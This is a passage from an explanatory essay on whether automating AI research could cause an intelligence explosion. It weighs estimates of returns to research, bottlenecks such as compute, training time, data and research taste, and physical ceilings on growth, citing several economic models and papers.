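These figures cover only gains in efficiency, meaning the same result with less computing power. Counting the new abilities that research gives AI raises the estimate, while accounting for limited computing power for experiments lowers it. After adjusting for both, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden arrived at a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Daniel Eth and Davidson reviewed the evidence in 2025 and, after allowing for limited computing power, settled on a range of 0.5 to 2. Progress would slow at the low end of this range and accelerate at the high end, so it remains unclear whether diminishing returns would stop the feedback loop.

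Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found the same problem in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and they describe the data on research effort and results as very imperfect. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of AI software's yearly efficiency gain that range from 1.5-fold in small systems to tenfold across the whole development process. If research effort triples every year, these imply values of r between about 0.4 and 2.1. The measures of effort are also poor. For example, companies' total staff numbers do not show how many employees are researchers.

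For chips, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill start from an r of about 5 for all research inputs and reduce it to 3 because human thinking is only part of the work. They then double it to 6, because more computing power can both run more AI researchers and train better ones, and lower it to about 4 because the easiest improvements are gone. They put the chance that AI progress would accelerate at about 50 per cent if AI improved only its software, 65 per cent if it improved only chip designs, and 80 per cent if AI and robots only built more chips. These figures leave out regulation and other human decisions that might slow progress.

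Feedback loops that are too weak to cause acceleration on their own can cause it together. If software and chips both improve, the amount of research AI can do grows at the sum of their growth rates, so their values of r add up. Software with an r of 0.7 and chips with an r of 0.5 would together give 1.2, which is above the threshold of 1 for acceleration. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 75 per cent if AI improves both software and chip designs, and at about 90 per cent if it also takes over chip production. They expect r to fall below 1 eventually even if it starts well above 1, for instance when a technology approaches a physical limit, so in their account any period of accelerating growth is part of an S-curve.

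### Weak returns can still produce a burst

Even if r is below 1, progress can suddenly speed up when a large workforce of AI systems takes over from human researchers. If λ = 1/2 and β = 1, then r and p are both 1/2. If efficiency A starts at 1 and dA/dt = A^(1/2), then A = (1 + t/2)², which reaches 36 after ten years. If research suddenly becomes ten times as productive, then dA/dt = 10A^(1/2) and A = (1 + 5t)², so efficiency rises 36-fold in one year instead of ten. With λ at 1/2, this takes a workforce a hundred times as large, but a company that can copy its AI researchers might manage that.

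Growth in efficiency soon slows. Efficiency rises 36-fold in the first year, 3.4-fold in the second and 2.1-fold in the third, but by only 23 per cent in the tenth.

Comparing the burst with the slower curve also makes it look larger than it would be in practice, because growth on that curve is slowing too. AI companies have kept efficiency growing at a fairly steady rate by hiring more researchers and buying more computers. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that efficiency triples every year, which is about a 59,000-fold increase in ten years. With an r of 1/2, a tenfold jump in research speed would raise efficiency 100-fold in about 20 months, by which time growth would have slowed to its old rate. The same gain would have taken roughly four years at the old rate.

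The next table shows how much research would have to speed up at the start to fit ten years of tripling into one year. It assumes that λ is 1/2 and that computing power stays fixed after the jump.

| Return to research (r) | Exponent (p) | Initial speed-up needed | Increase in workforce needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.83 | 0.9 | 18 times | About 330 times |
| 0.67 | 0.75 | 53 times | About 2,800 times |
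| 0.5 | 0.5 | 440 times | About 194,000 times |

If r is only slightly below 1, a large but conceivable increase in the research workforce would make progress explosive for a year. With an r of 1/2, the increase would have to be enormous. Diminishing returns can therefore prevent a burst of explosive progress, but they don't always do so when r is below 1.

### Two economic models from 2026

Two groups of economists applied models of this kind to AI in 2026 and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a network of research sectors in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. The model also includes an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes super-exponential if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh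 diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5 per cent of tasks in other sectors produced a singularity within six years.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that feedback in AI research is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. They multiply three quantities, and the product must be above 1 for acceleration to sustain itself.

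The first is the return to research, which they set at 1 because software efficiency and research effort both seem to triple every year. The second is the effect of greater efficiency on capability, which they measure with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 raises the index by about 6.5 points, so a doubling adds about 4.5. The third is the effect of greater capability on research effort. With the other two values fixed, the loop just sustains itself if each additional point on the index raises research productivity by about 15 per cent. A gain of 6.5 points would then multiply research effort by roughly the same factor as the efficiency improvement that produced it.

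To estimate the effect, the economists compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher on the index. When the earlier model came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. More recently, Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. A rate of 15 per cent a point would require a more than ninefold gain.

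The 9 per cent figure is probably too high as an average, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains and because human labour is only part of research effort. But it may be too low for the newest systems, since each point on the index seems to help research more than earlier points did. The 15 per cent threshold is uncertain too. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year, as the highest estimate suggests, while research effort still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, so the estimated 9 per cent would be enough for acceleration. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than the economists assumed, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

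The two results are compatible because they describe different situations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the feedback loop while people still do much of the research, and they omit economic feedback from their calculation, partly because they expect it to be slower. The six-year simulation starts with software research already fully automated and includes economic feedback and progress in other sectors. Basil Halperin worked on both papers, and Cunningham and colleagues use the network model in their own account of economic feedback. A loop too weak to accelerate progress today could become strong enough as AI takes over more of the work.

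The simulated singularity depends on an equation without a minimum generation time, so it is better evidence of how strongly growth might accelerate than of where it would end. Cunningham and colleagues expect that real acceleration could come in temporary "growth spurts", because AI will help with some parts of research more than others. Suppose AI gets very good at tuning the low-level programs that run on chips. If those programs already run at half their maximum possible efficiency, AI can at most double their efficiency. Progress could speed up for a while, then slow down once AI had made the available gains.

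### Burtsev's reproduction number

A fast rise in capability does not by itself show that AI is driving its own improvement. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, distinguishes the two with a reproduction number, similar to the average number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. Suppose a laboratory makes one small extra improvement. Its lead over where it would otherwise have been grows from one development cycle to the next if the reproduction number is above 1, and shrinks if it is below 1.

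Burtsev calculates the reproduction number as χa/σ. The term a is the amount by which better AI could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of this gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ measures how quickly research gets harder as capability rises. If a and σ are constant, χ is 1 and there is no delay, Burtsev's model reduces to the semi-endogenous model with a equal to λ and σ equal to β. The reproduction number then equals the return to research, r.

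A laboratory that spends much more on research can make rapid progress even with a reproduction number well below 1. In Burtsev's basic model, the extra spending speeds up both the feedback and the rise in difficulty, so their ratio stays the same. Conversely, when the reproduction number first rises just above 1, small leads grow so slowly that the process is hard to distinguish from ordinary progress. The length of a development cycle also limits how fast leads can grow. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, a lead takes at least ten months to double, however much the laboratory spends.

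Rising difficulty can later push the reproduction number back below 1. Burtsev assumes that any one approach to AI has a limit and that research gets harder without bound as capability approaches that limit. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning competence across many kinds of task, halfway to the limit, and superintelligence four-fifths of the way. The table shows his results for different feedback strengths, along with the peak reproduction numbers implied by his formula.

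| Scenario | Peak reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weak self-amplification | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Temporary takeoff | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The dates are not forecasts, since Burtsev had no direct measurements of the feedback or the rise in difficulty. He chose 24 years for the case without feedback because expert surveys gave median dates of around 2050. The differences between the rows are more informative. In the smooth-scaling scenario, the reproduction number never comes close to 1, yet superintelligence arrives 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. In the weak scenario, the number exceeds 1 only slightly and falls below it again well before AGI. AI keeps the capability it has gained when self-amplification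 ends, and the time from AGI to superintelligence still shrinks from 72 years to about 12.

The limit is the same in every row, so stronger feedback changes how soon AI approaches it but not how high it is. But this limit applies only to one approach to AI. A new architecture or training method could raise the limit and start another period of self-amplification, so progress might come in several bursts separated by slower periods.

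Improvements can also spread between companies. Suppose two companies each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Neither could sustain self-amplification alone, but together they could, because their combined number is 1.1. A company that studied only its own research could conclude that diminishing returns were stopping the feedback loop, even though progress across the industry had begun to accelerate.

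## How much could bottlenecks slow an explosion?

AI research needs computing power, data, time and good judgement as well as clever ideas. If one of these grows more slowly than the rest, it can become a bottleneck and limit the speed of the whole process. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper explains that the word comes from the way a bottle's narrow neck limits how fast liquid can leave it. A feedback loop could therefore run slowly even if the returns to research were high.

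### Chollet's argument

In "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" (2017), Chollet argued that intelligence always works inside a larger system of tools, institutions and other people, and that if one part improves, the others soon hold it back. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

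He wrote that self-improving systems are common and have not exploded. Better manufacturing robots help make better robots, a larger empire can raise a larger army, and a richer investor has more money to invest. Because of bottlenecks, diminishing returns and hostile reactions, such systems "tend to display linear or sigmoidal improvement". His main example was science. Physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, mathematics moves no faster than it did in 1920, and most measures of medical progress have risen in a straight line for decades.

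Yudkowsky replied that the world economy is also a self-improving system, and it has grown exponentially. Whenever an input ran short, people found a way round the shortage. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* makes the same point with historical figures for population and output per person. In *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with parts of the essay but thought science was accelerating, because scientists use their discoveries to build better tools. Yudkowsky broadly accepted that recent scientific progress had been linear. He blamed bureaucracy, which he did not expect to slow a single unified AI, but he offered little evidence for this.

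Chollet also observed that the numbers of programmers and transistors had grown exponentially for decades, while computers had become only slightly more useful. A reply in *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* is that people may experience an exponential improvement as a linear one. Felten, writing for CITP, made a similar argument with better data. Chess programs' ratings rose in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and the performance of chess algorithms grew exponentially. This argument also depends on the choice of scale.

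Even if we accept Chollet's choice of scale, linear progress can be fast. Suppose a science advances by one step each time its research effort doubles. If AI cut the doubling time from twenty years to two, progress would still be linear but ten times as fast.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, distinguishes a "persistent bottleneck" position like Chollet's from Christiano's view. Christiano expects a dramatic but continuous acceleration, while people who hold the bottleneck view expect no dramatic acceleration. Chollet's examples are a good reason to expect bottlenecks to slow progress, but he did not estimate by how much.

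### A step that stays slow

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can speed up everything except one step that takes ten days. Even if the other 90 days shrink to nothing, the project still takes ten days, so it can go at most ten times as fast. If that step takes only two days, the limit is 50 times. In general, if a step takes a share s of the time and nobody can speed it up, the whole process can go at most 1/s times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

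The limit that a slow step sets on a project's speed is hard to reach. If that step takes a share s of the original time and the rest of the work goes k times as fast, the whole project goes 1/(s + (1 − s)/k) times as fast. When the slow step takes 10 per cent of the time, the limit is 10 times the original speed. Doing everything else ten times as fast speeds up the project only 5.3 times, and doing it 100 times as fast speeds it up 9.2 times.

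By this calculation, any step that cannot be sped up limits the overall speed-up, but the limit may be high. Progress can become ten times as fast only if the slow share is below 10 per cent. If the share is 5 per cent, the rest of the work has to go 19 times as fast to achieve this. Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers' brains ran 1,000 times as fast, progress might go 50 times as fast, since they would still have to wait for experiments. This implies a slow share of about 2 per cent. A share of 20 per cent would limit the speed-up to five times.

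The share may also shrink as AI learns to do more of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as a range of tasks, some of which only people can do. As AI takes over the other tasks, people concentrate on the rest. If research needs every task in fixed proportions, a human-only share of 10 per cent limits output to ten times its original level. But researchers can often make up for less of one kind of work with more of another. With the flexibility Tadepalli assumes, the same 10 per cent would limit output to about 370 times its original level, even with unlimited AI labour on the other tasks.

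In this model, acceleration sustains itself only if the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks quickly enough and AI becomes more efficient at the tasks it can already do. Efficiency matters because automating more tasks spreads a fixed amount of computing power more thinly. Tadepalli expresses each requirement as a return to research that must be above 1. The estimates are 3.45 for the shrinking human share and 1.07 for efficiency, but both uncertainty ranges extend below 1. Acceleration occurred in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent.

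This suggests that tasks only people can do might be a smaller obstacle than many critics expect. However, Tadepalli used METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can do, to infer how fast the human share shrinks. If some tasks still need people for reasons unrelated to length, the share could stop shrinking, and the fixed limit would return. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

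### Researchers and computers

Developing AI requires experiments to find out whether ideas work, and those experiments need computers. A company could copy AI systems that do research, but it couldn't copy its computers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that once AI does expert-level research at today's running costs, a single leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands of researchers. How much a workforce a thousand times as large could achieve depends on how far extra thinking can make up for limited experiments, for instance through better experimental design or smaller tests.

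Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. The standard formula is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/ε. Here Y is the pace of progress, K is computing power, L is research labour and ε is the elasticity. The ½ coefficients give the two inputs equal weight.

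Suppose K stays at 1 while L grows. If the elasticity ε is below 1, then ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero and Y approaches (½)^(1/ρ). At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the limit is 2. At an elasticity of about 0.83, ρ is −0.2 and the limit is 32. The table shows how many times faster progress becomes.

| Elasticity | 100 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited labour |
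|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |

With 100 times the labour, the last three rows differ by less than a factor of two. Measurements at that stage might not reveal a bottleneck that would be decisive later.

Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in other parts of the economy mostly imply low limits. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts these estimates between about 0.45 and 0.87, which implies that unlimited labour would speed up progress between twofold and a hundredfold. Writers at Epoch AI used an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing to argue that an explosion driven by software alone would stall before efficiency had risen tenfold.

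In the Forethought note, Davidson considers such figures a weak guide to AI research. They come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while an explosion might change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Davidson thinks a maximum speed-up below tenfold is implausible, because unlimited expert labour could improve every part of the process, stop unpromising experiments early and learn more from small ones. This is a reasonable case for a higher elasticity, but it rests on what AI researchers imagine they could do with such help. The note gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could, in under a year, deliver a gain equivalent to 100,000 times more computing power for training.

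Even if progress can become more than ten times as fast, it may not reach the threshold of ten years of progress in one year, because the higher speed may last only briefly. Suppose that the efficiency of AI software now triples every year, that r is 1.2 and λ is 1/2, and that unlimited AI labour immediately makes progress 32 times as fast, which is the most that extra labour can achieve. Progress then slows as ideas get harder to find. The first year brings about six years of progress at the old pace, and the second only about a year and a half.

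This calculation assumes that a fixed set of computers never becomes more useful for research. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* criticises the debate for relying on a formula that describes a single period. If researchers double the efficiency of their algorithms, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given kind. Labour and experiments both grow, which raises the limit on speed.

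### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to measure the elasticity of substitution at leading AI companies, meaning how easily they can replace researchers with computing power or the reverse. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity from how much more computing power per researcher a company buys when researchers become more expensive relative to computing power. A larger increase means a higher elasticity.

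They tried two descriptions of research. In one, the input is computing power itself. In the other, it is the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest training runs, so research needs more computing power as those runs grow. The table shows the elasticity they found under each description.

| Data used | Computing power | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
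| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

An elasticity of 2.58 means that labour can readily replace computing power. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but Whitfill and Wu could not statistically distinguish their estimate of −0.10 from zero. An elasticity of zero means that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

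The answers differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions. Computing power got much cheaper, but training runs grew so fast that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies also spent a growing share of their money on computing, either because it had become cheap and they bought more of it, or because they needed near-frontier experiments and had to pay more for them.

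The data cannot settle which description is right. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used about nine times as much for experiments as for final training runs that year. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the elasticities would not change, but they could if the true ratio shifted over time. The elasticity in the first column also depends on how prices are calculated. A different method lowers it to 0.89, which, with equal weights, would limit the speed-up to about 300 times.

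Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems right. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice as many researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Even an intermediate elasticity could prevent acceleration. Ho and Whitfill considered an elasticity of exactly 1, at which there is no fixed limit on speed. They estimated that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, so adding labour alone has a third of the effect of adding both. This correction cuts their estimates of r to a third, putting them all below 1. Without it, their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would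 become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

The main disagreement is therefore about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson identifies one key question as whether improvements found on small models also work on large ones. If they do, better algorithms let a company run more useful experiments on the same computers. If researchers always have to test near the largest scale, better algorithms make the experiments and the largest training runs more efficient in the same proportion, so the company can't run more experiments near that scale.

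Forethought points out that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell sharply over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithms did not improve more slowly. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck argument, but weaker evidence against a milder version, because companies were also hiring researchers and adding computing power for smaller experiments during those years.

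### Training runs take time

Some steps take time however many researchers and computers a company has. According to Chan and colleagues, the most important is training a new model, which can currently take three months or more. If every generation needed a three-month training run, there could be at most four generations a year. To fit ten years of progress into one year, each generation would have to bring as much progress as two and a half years did at the old pace.

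That is conceivable if an enormous AI workforce prepares many improvements for each run. But researchers cannot make every discovery at once, because some depend on the results of others. Ho and Whitfill point out that even an infinite number of copies of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, could not make infinite progress in five minutes. The usual growth equations have no such limit, so they exaggerate how suddenly progress would jump when research is automated.

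Companies can work around long training runs by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training, the shorter stages of training that follow the main run. They can also train more efficiently. If training became three times as efficient, a three-month run could reach the same capability in one month. But a company that uses the whole gain to shorten the run cannot also use it to train a better model. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how far companies could take either method.

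### Data

Language models learned mostly from text on the internet. Chan and colleagues cite projections that the supply of such text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Companies have found a partial substitute in mathematics and programming, where models attempt many problems, a computer checks the answers, and the models learn from the attempts that worked. This method suits AI research fairly well, because an AI system can change a training program and measure the result. It suits biology less well, because experiments may be slow, expensive and hard to interpret.

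Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* presents both sides of the argument. Davidson expects AI researchers to find algorithms that learn from much less data. Waymo's driverless cars needed many orders of magnitude more practice than the roughly 20 hours a teenager takes to learn to drive. He also expects spending to help, as AI companies already pay outside suppliers billions of dollars a year for data.

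Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, an AI policy research centre, replied that much of the necessary data does not exist, because research and chip-making depend on knowledge that experts have never written down. Even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, Reed thought it would take months to collect enough recordings, and the first attempt to learn from them would fail. He expected such problems to lengthen an AI takeoff by several years. The head of a company that builds training environments for AI similarly said that his projects need experts in attacking AI systems, but there are few good ones to hire.

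Reed's argument applies most clearly to skills that nobody has recorded. Davidson's example of the teenager shows that a much more efficient learner is possible, but not that AI researchers could build one quickly. A delay of several years would matter a great deal to a forecast of superintelligence within months, but much less to whether an explosion is possible at all.

### Judgement about what to try

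AI may carry out experiments well but choose them badly. Researchers call the ability to pick promising ideas "taste", and if only people had it, their decisions would limit the pace of research. Chan and colleagues report that by August 2026, AI did 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent in March. If the other 74 per cent went no faster, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast, even if AI did its share instantly. This understates the gain, because AI also helps people with the rest, but it shows how much the remaining human tasks can limit the overall speed.

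The best evidence that AI can learn research taste comes from another comparison at Anthropic, which Cunningham and colleagues describe. Claude models released in 2025 made better decisions about AI research than human researchers half the time. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time.

Choosing between next steps is easier than deciding what a research programme should aim for, and AI still has weaknesses in detailed work too. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Reed doubted that even a very good automated researcher would be equally good at inventing new paradigms. An AI without that ability could still cause a burst of progress within the current approach, but it might then have to wait for people to find the next one.

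### Lambert's lossy loop

In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) accepts that AI will become central to building AI and expects at least a year of rapid progress, but thinks the trend will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight. He thinks an explosion requires a closed loop in which models keep building their successors, larger gains from each new model, and no loss of efficiency along the way. He expects friction to undermine all three.

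Lambert's first example is that the research that AI can automate is too narrow. AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text. But a lower error does not always make a model more useful, and the best human researchers get many improvements to work together. He estimates that over 90 per cent of the difficulty of good post-training is in getting the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. He also expects more waste and repetition as companies assign more agents to a problem.

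Growth models already account for researchers duplicating one another's work, which makes λ less than 1. The other losses could matter more. In the reproduction-number model, small leads grow from one development cycle to the next if the reproduction number is above 1. Losing 40 per cent of each gain would lower a reproduction number of 1.5 to 0.9 and end the self-amplification, but losing 20 per cent would lower it only to 1.2. Lambert's conclusion therefore depends on the size of the losses, which he does not estimate.

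### Level, pace and delay

A shortage of computing power for training could limit how capable AI becomes, however good its algorithms are. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms help only up to a point set by the size of the training run, after which capability rises only with more computing power. They cite evidence that past improvements in algorithms have mostly helped large training runs, though researchers may have found these because companies were building ever larger models. A lack of real-world data could set a similar limit in subjects such as biology, even while AI kept improving at programming.

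A shortage of experiments, a minimum length for training runs or a fixed share of work that humans must do would limit the pace of progress. If one of these bottlenecks held progress to five times its old speed, growth would not count as explosive, but six years would still bring thirty years of progress at the old rate. Extra hardware can relieve the shortage of experiments, but not quickly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that it takes one to two years to build a data centre and four to five to build an advanced chip factory from scratch.

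If AI can eventually learn judgement and unrecorded expertise, lacking them would only delay the start of an explosion, because a company could then copy the skills to all its AI researchers. If AI never learned them, people would have to keep doing that part of the work, which would permanently limit the pace. A delay could also make the eventual acceleration sharper, because more computing power would be available when it began. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, an explosion that started two years later would begin with about eleven times as much.

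## How far off are the ceilings, and how fast could they be approached?

AI can make ten years of progress in one year only if ten years of progress are still possible. A bottleneck limits the pace of improvement, and companies may find a way around it, but a ceiling limits the total improvement possible. If the ceiling is close, an intelligence explosion could end early even with high returns to research and plenty of computers.

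### Why growth must stop somewhere

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a small amount of heat. At room temperature, one joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple one metre, is enough for at most 3 × 10^20 erasures. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that a simple arithmetic operation on two 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, mainly because two numbers go in and only one comes out. That gives a maximum of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10^13, so they could become about three million times as efficient.

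Landauer's limit covers only operations that destroy information. Reversible computing, which preserves enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle lose less energy per operation. But the supply of energy is finite too. If the world's energy use kept growing by 2.3 per cent a year, it would equal the sun's entire output in about 1,350 years.

Economic growth runs into a similar problem. In *This Can't Go On*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky calculates that growth of 2 per cent a year would make the world economy about 3 × 10^70 times as large in 8,200 years. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. Some readers objected that people could keep making life better without using more material. In a follow-up, *More on “multiple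 world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky replies that he can imagine technology that would support so much value per atom, but he wouldn't bet on it.

Karnofsky recounts in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* that other readers shrugged and asked him to call back in a few thousand years. That response is reasonable if the economy grows at 2 per cent a year. At 30 per cent, it would grow by the same factor in about 620 years, and at tenfold a year, in about 70.

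### Ceilings below the physical limits

Ord lists several kinds of ceiling, the highest of which is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world. It could lose a game if its opponent had too large an advantage, and it might be unable to predict chaotic systems or the behaviour of other agents. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about twenty days.

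Such limits may still be far above human ability. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, a paper first written in 2016, looks at research on human expertise and concludes that the limits on prediction are real but leave room for AI to improve substantially on human intelligence.

In *Can intelligence explode?*, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012) distinguishes an explosion of intelligence from an explosion of speed and asks whether intelligence has an upper bound. It clearly does on some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, where a perfect player never loses and a faster computer would only find the same moves sooner. But a bound on intelligence would not necessarily prevent an explosion. A machine no cleverer than a good scientist but a thousand times faster could do a thousand years of thinking in a year, though it would still have to wait for experiments.

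Ord places the limit of what a given amount of resources can support below the limit of intelligence itself. Even the best possible hardware and algorithms would be limited by the resources of our solar system, which has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars. Expansion beyond it would be slow, because nothing travels faster than light, and the resources within reach would grow at most with the cube of time.

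Particular technologies may have much lower ceilings. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that today's kind of chip could become only about 200 times as efficient, whereas Landauer's limit allows a three-million-fold gain. Similarly, the best possible neural network might use a computer much less efficiently than some other kind of algorithm would. Gaps in the training data could set another ceiling. The lowest ceiling Ord describes comes from the AI system that starts the process, which might improve itself a few times and then get stuck.

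An intelligence explosion could stop long before the system is near optimal, because the system's own size or complexity could make it too hard to improve further. Ord therefore thinks it is a mistake to assume, as people sometimes do, that only the highest ceiling could stop an explosion, and so to treat the resulting system as all-knowing or perfectly rational. Two explosions that began with different systems could end at different levels, and we could not predict those levels from the laws of physics.

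### Three types of explosion

To estimate how much room is left, Davidson and colleagues use "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by how efficiently software uses it. In recent years it has grown about tenfold a year. A thousandfold increase has brought roughly as large an improvement as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

They expect AI to take over software research first, then chip research, and finally chip manufacturing. A software explosion would need only improvements in software. If these weren't enough, AI might still cause what they call an AI-technology explosion by also improving chip technology, or a full-stack explosion in which AI and robots build the chips as well. The table shows how far each could go.

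| Type of explosion | What it adds | Room for that improvement | Total room | Main delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Better algorithms, data and training | 10^12 | 10^12 | About three months to train a new model |
| AI-technology | Better chips | 10^6 | 10^18 | Many months to produce new chips |
| Full-stack | More chips | 10^5 on Earth, or 10^14 with all the sun's energy | 10^23 or 10^32 | Years to build factories |

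The software estimate starts from human learning. If the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, thirty years of learning takes about 10^24 operations. Forethought guessed that GPT-6, then a future model, would take 10^29 operations to train, and assumed that each of these would be about as useful as an operation in the brain. Matching human learning would then make training 100,000 times as efficient, or five factors of ten. People also learn less efficiently than physics allows, so there may be another four to ten factors of ten to gain beyond the human level. The total is nine to fifteen factors of ten, with a midpoint of twelve.

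This number is very uncertain. If the first AI able to replace human researchers took only 10^26 operations to train, the gap to human learning would be two factors of ten instead of five. Davidson and colleagues give about 13 factors of ten in their summary but about 12 in the main text.

The figure for chip technology comes from Landauer's limit, so it has a firmer basis. But it describes what physics permits, which may be far more than engineers can build.

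For chip production, Forethought starts from the electricity that AI chips use, about 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's supply. That share might rise a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth might increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold, for a combined factor of 300,000. Capturing all the sun's energy from space would allow a further billion-fold increase. These estimates assume that people would be willing to devote a large part of the sunlight reaching the Earth to energy production. Forethought calls the whole analysis a rough research note.

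At the recent pace of tenfold a year, AI software would reach its estimated ceiling in twelve years. At ten times that pace, it would take just over one year. Davidson and colleagues suggest that progress could conceivably reach a maximum of about 100 times the recent pace, with effective compute doubling roughly every day. If software kept up that pace, it would reach its ceiling in forty days. Developers can already test some improvements to a trained model within a day. For chip production, Davidson and colleagues point out that a population of fruit flies, and so the number of fruit-fly brains, can double about once a day. This is weak evidence about factories, since a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, and they do not offer the maximum pace as a forecast.

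They find three scenarios fairly plausible. In a gradual scenario, software and chip research are not enough to speed up growth, which accelerates only as robots expand the whole industry. In a bumpy one, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold and then slows, and chips slowly take over as the source of growth. In a rapid one, software improves a millionfold or more within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips, so there is no noticeable pause. The bumpy scenario would be an explosion with two plateaus, the first of them temporary.

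### A simulated software explosion

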